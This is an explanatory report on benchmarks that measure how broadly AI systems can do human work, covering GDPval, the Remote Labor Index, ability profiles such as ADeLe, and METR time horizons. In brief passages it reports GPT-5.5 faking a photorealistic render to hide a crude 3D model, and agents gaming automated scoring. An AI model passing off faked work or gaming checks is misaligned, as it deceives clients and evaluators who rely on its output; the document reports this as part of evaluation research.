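In February 2026 the best model scored 74% on GDPval and the best agent scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor with tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The best score on that test was 30%.

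| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Source of tasks | written by professionals | written by professionals, then made harder for models | past freelance projects |
| Information supplied | what the task needs | much more than the task needs | what the task needs |
| Usual output | documents and spreadsheets | short text answers | video, audio, images, 3D models |
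| Grading | experts compare with human work | AI checks a list of facts | evaluators compare with human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length does not seem to fully explain why scores differ across the three benchmarks. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take a person under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. But within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher on longer projects. Models failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but took minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three but only the middle score.

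GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply everything a task needs, so supplied context explains little of the gap between their scores. It does make GDPval's tasks easier than most office work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to lay out the result, GPT-5 did worse. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones, which may partly explain why its scores are lower than GDPval's even though its tasks are shorter.

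Neither benchmark's grading standard is clearly stricter. In GDPval, a model's deliverable loses if the expert grader prefers the professional's version, even when a client could use both. Graders for the Remote Labor Index judge whether a client would accept the work, which sounds more lenient, but they also judge whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version did.

File types and sampling explain the gap between the two tests' headline rates much better. GDPval started from a list of occupations, and more than half of its tasks involve research, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index started from freelancers' portfolios and kept only work that evaluators could see or hear in a browser, so it leans toward multimedia and leaves out back-end programming, a strong area for AI. The few projects that agents completed in 2025 included report writing, data collection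 and code for interactive charts, along with some audio editing and logo design. So on the kinds of work the two tests share, their results differed less than their headline rates did.

The 2025 models made errors even in familiar office formats. On GDPval, GPT-5 made serious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files, and in 64% after OpenAI told it to inspect its slides. An AI that cannot reliably lay out a slide is unlikely to complete a freelance brief like one that required a clean 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds.

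The two tests differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributes to the gap in scores. Neither overall rate is an estimate of the share of all computer-based work that AI can do. GDPval's tasks were selected from well-paid digital occupations, the Remote Labor Index's were selected from freelance media and design work, and both leave out work that requires going back to the client with questions. Brand and Burnham expect that when AI scores highly, people will delegate more separate tasks to it and spend more time planning and checking, before AI takes over whole jobs.

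### Automated graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so both teams tried to automate it. OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgment as 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human won, and defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. By this measure, agreement was 66% between the automated grader and human experts, and 71% between human experts.

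The five-point gap is small, but the agreement rate between human graders is also low. Two graders picking winners at random, with no ties, would agree 50% of the time. The automated grader was also less reliable on the most capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favor their own output. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them, for example when they required internet access or close listening to sounds other than speech.

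The Center for AI Safety's automated judge for the Remote Labor Index had a more serious problem. The researchers set its pass mark so that it matched the human evaluators' combined rate of 3.3% on four earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models nearly correctly (a rank correlation of 0.90) but overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic view of a bathroom. Anyone who opened the accompanying 3D file could see that the bathroom model was crude and untextured, but an AI that is bad at using 3D software is also bad at checking work made with it. An automated judge can therefore help to rank models, but its pass rates must be checked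 against human judgments again whenever the models improve.

### One model, several rankings

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval on the public tasks. An AI judge compares models' deliverables with one another but not with human work, so the results rank the models and don't measure how often they would beat professionals. The ranking uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. On the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830. That gap gives Opus about a 55% chance of winning a comparison between them, and each rating has a margin of error of 26 or 27 points, so the two are effectively level. Fable 5.2 completes nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 but has no lead on these office tasks.

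Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 was also uneven. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled, but on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office assignments, the share of grading criteria met rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Anthropic says the new model is particularly strong in 3D design, hardware and animation, which matter much more in the index's freelance projects than in office work.

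A new model can get worse at one part of a task while improving at another. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher on AA-Briefcase than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on analysis but worse on presentation, where Sol still led all models. A model that scores high on these tests may also fall short of a particular employer's standard. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard on tasks from its own work.

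## Scoring models against lists of human mental abilities

Work samples show how well a model does the kinds of jobs in the sample. Some researchers instead score a model on each of a list of mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning. The lists come from psychology and usually have between eight and twenty entries, compared with O\*NET's thousands of tasks. If most tasks draw on the same few abilities, researchers could use a model's scores on those abilities to predict how it will do on untested tasks, and so estimate its coverage.

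### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The best-known list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many different tests and used factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. CHC theory arranges the results in layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing come below it, and each broad ability contains narrow ones such as spatial scanning. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-to-one now follow this structure.

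*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory to AI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its AGI score covers ten areas worth 10 points each, with each area's points divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and one each for planning and adapting to unstated rules. The score leaves out physical skills and specialized job knowledge.

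| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability listed, broad or narrow. A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored had no abilities. Three areas did not improve, and the lowest area score stayed at zero because neither model could store what it learned from new experience.

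The points are too coarse to show some progress. GPT-5 got none of the two points for visual reasoning, but Khoja, who co-authored the definition, and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that it scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark. GPT-4o had scored 43.8%, and people average 88.9%. Both GPT models also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but Khoja and Hiscott found that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often, at close to human rates.

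The definition has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples, and graders choose the best tests available at the time. Developers therefore cannot simply train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different totals. A difference of a few points between models scored by different people therefore means little. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by a score of zero on memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Averages that penalize gaps would give such a model a lower total.

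The 57% score is for a model released in August 2025, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any newer models to their website. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers reposted Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja added that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

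### Strengths that cover for gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI systems often look more general than they are because a strong ability covers for a weak one. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and describe two:

- A long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, covers for missing long-term memory. A programmer can give the model an entire codebase every time instead of relying on it to remember yesterday's work. This is expensive, and it breaks down on tasks that build up context over days or weeks.
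- A search tool covers for unreliable recall. The model looks facts up instead of retrieving them from what it learned in training. Looking things up in a database does not give the model a memory of its own experience with a particular user or project.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because people use the whole system and outsiders often cannot separate its parts. The paper acknowledges that this is odd, since by the same logic a person would become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

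Whether to test a system with its tools depends on the claim the test is meant to support. An employer who wants to know whether a system can answer customers' questions has no reason to penalize it for searching a database. But a workaround that succeeds on a one-hour test may fail on a three-week project, so testing with tools supports a broad claim only if some tasks are long enough to reveal such failures.

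A weak ability can also pull down scores in areas where the model is strong. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete patterns of shapes, Khoja and Hiscott found that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles were described in text instead of shown as images. With the text versions, the models did better than most people. Their low scores on the image versions seem to come more from poor vision than from poor reasoning.

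### How ADeLe builds an ability profile

The ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method addresses this problem by rating how much of each ability a test item requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed it in four steps, described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

1. Write the scales. There are 18, each running from 0 (the item does not need this at all) to 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a person. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.
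2. Rate the items. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.
3. Find the model's level on each scale. The researchers take the items on which no other demand is higher, and plot how often the model succeeds at each level. They then fit an S-shaped curve, and the model's ability is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success.
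4. Predict success on new items. A separate program for each model learns from the model's past results how the demand ratings relate to success. It also takes into account how easy an item is to guess. For a new item, it gives a probability that the model will succeed.

The curve in step 3 has the form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − d)))

Here d is the item's demand level, θ is the model's ability, and k sets how sharply success falls as demand rises. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. If k were 1, the model would succeed on about 79% of items at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

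An ability estimated this way depends much less on the mix of easy and hard questions than an average score does. Llama averaged 62% on the natural science items. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 items would lower that average to below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, so the estimated ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also requires no data from other models. The ADeLe Team considers this a major advantage over factor analysis, whose results depend on which models are included.

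The demand ratings also show what existing benchmarks test. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks said they were measuring with the abilities the items required. The best match was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine of the 14 scored zero. If a row in a release table is labelled "reasoning", for example, the label is therefore poor evidence that a higher score on that row means better reasoning. Most items also required neither spatial reasoning nor an understanding of other minds, so a model could do well overall while being weak at both.

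### How well ADeLe predicts success

The usual measure for predictions of this kind is AUROC. It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. An AUROC of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the predictions were correct.

| Model | Tasks the predictor had seen | New tasks |
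|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The predictions were only slightly worse on new tasks than on new questions from familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues also trained predictors on the text of the questions instead of demand ratings. These distinguished successes from failures about as well as the ratings-based predictors on familiar tasks, but substantially worse on new tasks and benchmarks.

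Performance on new tasks is the more important result for judging breadth. But even the new tasks came from published text benchmarks, which were not designed for agents, and the 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier. So the results do not show that the same scales would predict whether an agent can finish a freelance animation project. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build versions for newer models and agents.

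### The OECD and Google DeepMind lists

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, cover nine domains: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, vision, handling objects, robotic intelligence, critical thinking (together with metacognition), and a combined domain for memory, learning and knowledge. Each domain has five levels with written descriptions, and experts decide which description best fits current AI. They placed leading language models at about level 3 for language and GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction.

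Policymakers can understand such levels without statistics, but a single level often combines skills that AI systems have to very different degrees. For example, Sony's robot dog AIBO is also at level 2 for social interaction. It has a body and a basic identity, which GPT-4o lacks, but it is worse at solving social problems. In problem solving, the experts rated language models at level 3 for handling questions in everyday language but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problems the models could solve. These ratings describe the models of the time, and experts have to revise the ratings by hand as AI improves.

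Google DeepMind's framework, published in March 2026, has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers propose to measure them in three stages:

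1. Test the AI system on private tasks for each faculty, with an independent group checking the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Report the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

The human sample makes the scores easier to interpret, because a percentile shows what share of people a system would beat. GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 for visual processing does not show this. However, the comparison is with adults in general, so for skilled work it is a much easier test than the one in the Levels of AGI grid. A system could beat most adults at problem solving and still be worse than most accountants at accounting.

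The framework's only profiles so far are made-up examples. Its researchers say there are few good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google DeepMind launched a public contest to create the missing ones.

The four lists disagree about what to include:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | OECD | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10 areas | 18 scales | 9 domains | 10 faculties |
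| How a model gets its level | graders award points | curve fitted to test results | experts match it to a description | percentile among adults |
| Social skills | spread across other areas | one scale | one domain | one faculty |
| Speed | one area | no scale | no domain | measured separately |
| Physical skills | left out | left out | two domains | movement, under generation |

A model that became faster but no more accurate would score higher on Hendrycks and colleagues' list and the same on the other three.

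### Matching abilities to workplace tasks

Ability profiles are more useful to an employer if they connect to particular kinds of work. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted ADeLe for this purpose. They wrote a new list of 18 abilities and had two AI models rate the demands of about 19,500 benchmark items. They dropped two abilities because the models' ratings disagreed, and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because many items that required one ability also required others.

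The six AI systems tested had similar strengths and weaknesses. All were strong in semantic memory (general knowledge), language and social cognition, and weak in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of view). The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 4.25 in planning, compared with 2.37 for the runner-up. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language. The test included several small, cheap models and none released after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the weak areas may have changed since.

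The unevenness within each profile is harder to interpret. Prunty and colleagues set the demand levels separately for each ability and do not assume that level 4 on one is as hard as level 4 on another. Average estimated ability was 5.59 for semantic memory and 1.22 for reasoning about how to use things, but the systems' accuracy on items that required those abilities was almost the same, at 59.0% and 56.8%. Much of the gap therefore depends on how the raters scored demand and on the statistical model. Comparing two systems on the same ability does not require matching levels across abilities.

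To find out what work requires, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six job areas, from warehousing to programming. Each person chose their five most important activities from a list of 18. For each activity, they picked the five abilities that mattered most and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is then a weighted average:

log S = Σ wₖ × cₖ

Here wₖ is the share of points that employees gave ability k, and cₖ is the system's estimated level of that ability on a logarithmic scale. If an activity depended 60% on language and 40% on planning, a system with a level of 4 in language and 2 in planning would score 3.2.

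Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. This is weaker evidence of breadth than 18 independent results would be, because employees weighted the abilities similarly for most activities, with planning, knowledge, memory and language near the top almost everywhere. The 18 scores are therefore largely the same average. The order of the other systems changed mainly for social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini moved up.

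Suitability scores can help a company decide where to try AI first, but they are not probabilities of success. Employees rated how important an ability is to an activity, not how much of it the activity demands. Language may be essential to a receptionist's job without the job requiring exceptional language skills. Prunty and colleagues' method recovered the known abilities of simulated AI systems well, but they have not yet checked whether the suitability scores match performance on real workplace tasks.

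### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory groups abilities by how test scores vary among people, and AI systems' scores may not vary in the same way. An adult who can solve a hard mathematics problem can almost certainly count the objects in a picture, so a psychologist can infer one ability from the other, but this inference may fail for an AI system. Prunty and colleagues point out that a language model might also pass a theory-of-mind test by matching it to similar puzzles in its training data, and then fail in an unfamiliar situation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* accepts that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI and that AI systems may have abilities people lack.

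The choice of categories can have a large effect on a score. Zhou and colleagues think working memory and processing speed are of little use for describing AI systems, but these two areas make up a fifth of the AGI score and account for 13 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost. Dropping both would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 63% (50 out of 80 points).

Human categories are still worth keeping because people understand them and they allow comparisons between machines and people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* classifies what a system can accomplish, regardless of how, so a machine that reasons in an unfamiliar way can still get a reasoning score. This does not resolve the worry about theory-of-mind tests, though, because a system that relies on familiar puzzles may accomplish much less outside the test.

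The ADeLe Team replies that testing predictions can determine whether a set of categories is useful. If human-style categories were unrelated to how AI systems succeed and fail, ratings based on them would not predict results on new tasks. ADeLe's average AUROC of 0.80 on such tasks is good evidence that its scales measure something real about language models.

This result supports the 18 scales as a set but does not confirm each one. Many of the demands rise together, so the ratings may partly measure an item's general difficulty. The ADeLe Team found that the scale for how long an item takes a person was very predictive by itself, although adding the other scales improved the predictions. The team also found that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as researchers test them against results and keep the useful ones. If so, several lists could predict equally well, and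 good predictions would not show that any one of them describes how a machine's abilities are organized.

The other lists have not yet been tested this way. Researchers could rate the same items with the categories from each list, train a predictor on each set of ratings, and compare the predictors on tasks left out of training. To support claims about work, those tasks would need to include real jobs. Prunty and colleagues suggest that human categories might fail for coding, because programmers say they rely on planning and practiced skills, while an AI system may succeed by recognizing patterns in code.

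## Measuring task length and comparing it across fields

ADeLe rates the difficulty of a task on scales written for the purpose. A simpler measure of difficulty is how long the task takes a skilled person. Working time has the same units in every field, so in principle researchers can use it to compare a model's level in programming with its level in driving. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses working time to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%.

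### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization applied it to the second version of its task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1):

1. Collect the tasks. TH1.1 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
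2. Time skilled people. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours.
3. Run the AI agent six times on each task. Reviewers then check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time.
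5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's original software tasks β averaged about 0.6, which makes that factor about 1.8. A model with a 10-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would have these chances:

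| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by β (0.6) gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or two hours in this case. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in their data. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or three minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

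Horizons at high reliability also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Moss's reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it.

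The fitted curve can even show a decline that did not happen, because it has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that doing better on long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.8, which gives an 80% horizon of about 72 minutes. Its successor does equally well on short tasks and better on long ones, which flattens the curve. If the successor's 50% horizon is five hours and its β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only about 44 minutes.

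### What a 50% horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

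METR times people who have never seen the project, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often finish sooner. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do half of what an experienced programmer does in a day.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon depends partly on luck and partly on which tasks the model can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If task length alone had set the chance of success, this would have happened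 in only about 60% of pairs. A model's capabilities are therefore jagged even among software tasks of the same length, and a single horizon doesn't show which tasks it reliably fails.

### From four minutes to a working week

Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster since, and Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

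| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The first four figures come from METR's older suites. When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1 in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new horizons fell within the old margins of error. The new suite soon became too easy for the best models as well. To find the point where success drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and few were left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, a difference of more than a year of progress at recent rates. When METR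 added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the new suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year. The update also tested models on work that requires judgment, and they did much worse.

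The old and new figures are reasonably consistent, since a 12-hour horizon in February that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in a little over six months. But the earlier estimate was so uncertain that almost any recent growth rate would have been consistent with it, and "a working week" is best read as an order of magnitude. That is still well above most expectations. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

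### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if each task's human time were exact, but the times are rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts at a task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

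ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, carried this uncertainty through to the results:

- The horizons' margins of error widened by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10-hour horizon could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.
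- Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest.
- Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that changes every human time by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double, but the ratio between one model and the next would stay the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reports.

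### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. f is the same for every model, and it can rise at any rate or stay level, but it cannot fall. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

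The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes required much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had covered every family. Both versions had better point estimates than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures.

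Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original margins of error. The correction makes little difference to recent horizons because the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The reanalysis also does not dispute the exponential trend. However, once rescaled, the α values from the second version reproduce METR's original horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than that version's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on its tasks better than it measures task length.

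The rate at which difficulty rises with task length could also change above about 30 hours, where TH1.1 had no tasks.

### Nine benchmarks compared in July 2025

All these horizons come from software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, using public scores, to test whether other fields followed the same trend.

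For some benchmarks, METR had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, so it could estimate both h and β. For others, it had only a model's overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both. In those cases, METR assumed that β was 0.6, as on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon h that would produce the model's score.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes, and a model scores 62% overall. With a β of 0.6, the model's estimated horizon is 40 minutes, because that horizon predicts success rates of 86%, 65% and 35%, which average 62%. With a β of 1.0, the estimate would only fall to about 35 minutes. But for a model that scores 95%, the estimate would be nearly 16 hours with a β of 0.6 and about 5 hours with a β of 1.0. Both of these figures are extrapolations far beyond the benchmark's longest tasks,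 which take 80 minutes.

METR ran into this problem with LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a true β well above 0.6, where the shortcut gave horizons that were much too long for high scores. On METR's own software tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's.

| Field | Horizon of the best models, early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
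| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | a different method, based on time between failures | about 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | no meaningful trend |

Visual computer use means operating websites and desktop programs as a person would. METR estimated that agents were about two years further behind in this area than in software and mathematics. One explanation was poor tools. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of failures on that desktop benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. This may not explain why time horizons were equally short on WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it.

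Progress in self-driving was markedly slower than in the other fields. Data on Tesla's driving software gave a doubling time of about 20 months, compared with three months for contest mathematics. Even so, METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

This is fairly weak evidence about work in general. METR warned that any one benchmark's result was noisy, and many of the human times were estimates. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to run and score, which are the easiest to train on, and they may choose fields where they expect progress soon. The nine benchmarks cover hardly any of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

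### Changes since the comparison

The software figures are now far out of date, because the horizon has grown more than 20-fold, from about 100 minutes to about a working week. METR could not simply repeat the comparison on the same tests, because some of them are close to saturated. In 2025, METR had already found that the best models did about as well on long questions as on short ones on the science test GPQA Diamond. Without a drop in performance on longer questions, METR cannot calculate a horizon.

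The past year's results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that some weak areas have since improved quickly. This fits METR's expectation that fields with short horizons would also see fast growth, but the index measures an automation rate rather than a horizon, so it cannot be used to count doublings.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons from internal use at OpenAI and Google with those a METR-style trend would predict for the same models. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

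The size of that gap is uncertain. The longer horizons are extrapolations from the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks, not METR measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the requests in a company's records were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But METR's own results give reason to expect a gap in this direction, since agents did worse on its messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking it.

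### Where length does not predict difficulty

A horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for AI. In software they usually are, probably because a longer task has more steps and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models on it had a β below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

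Video questions failed this check. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, or about 17 hours. This doesn't mean the model could do 17 hours of human work, because a person can skip through a long video and answer in far less time than it takes to play.

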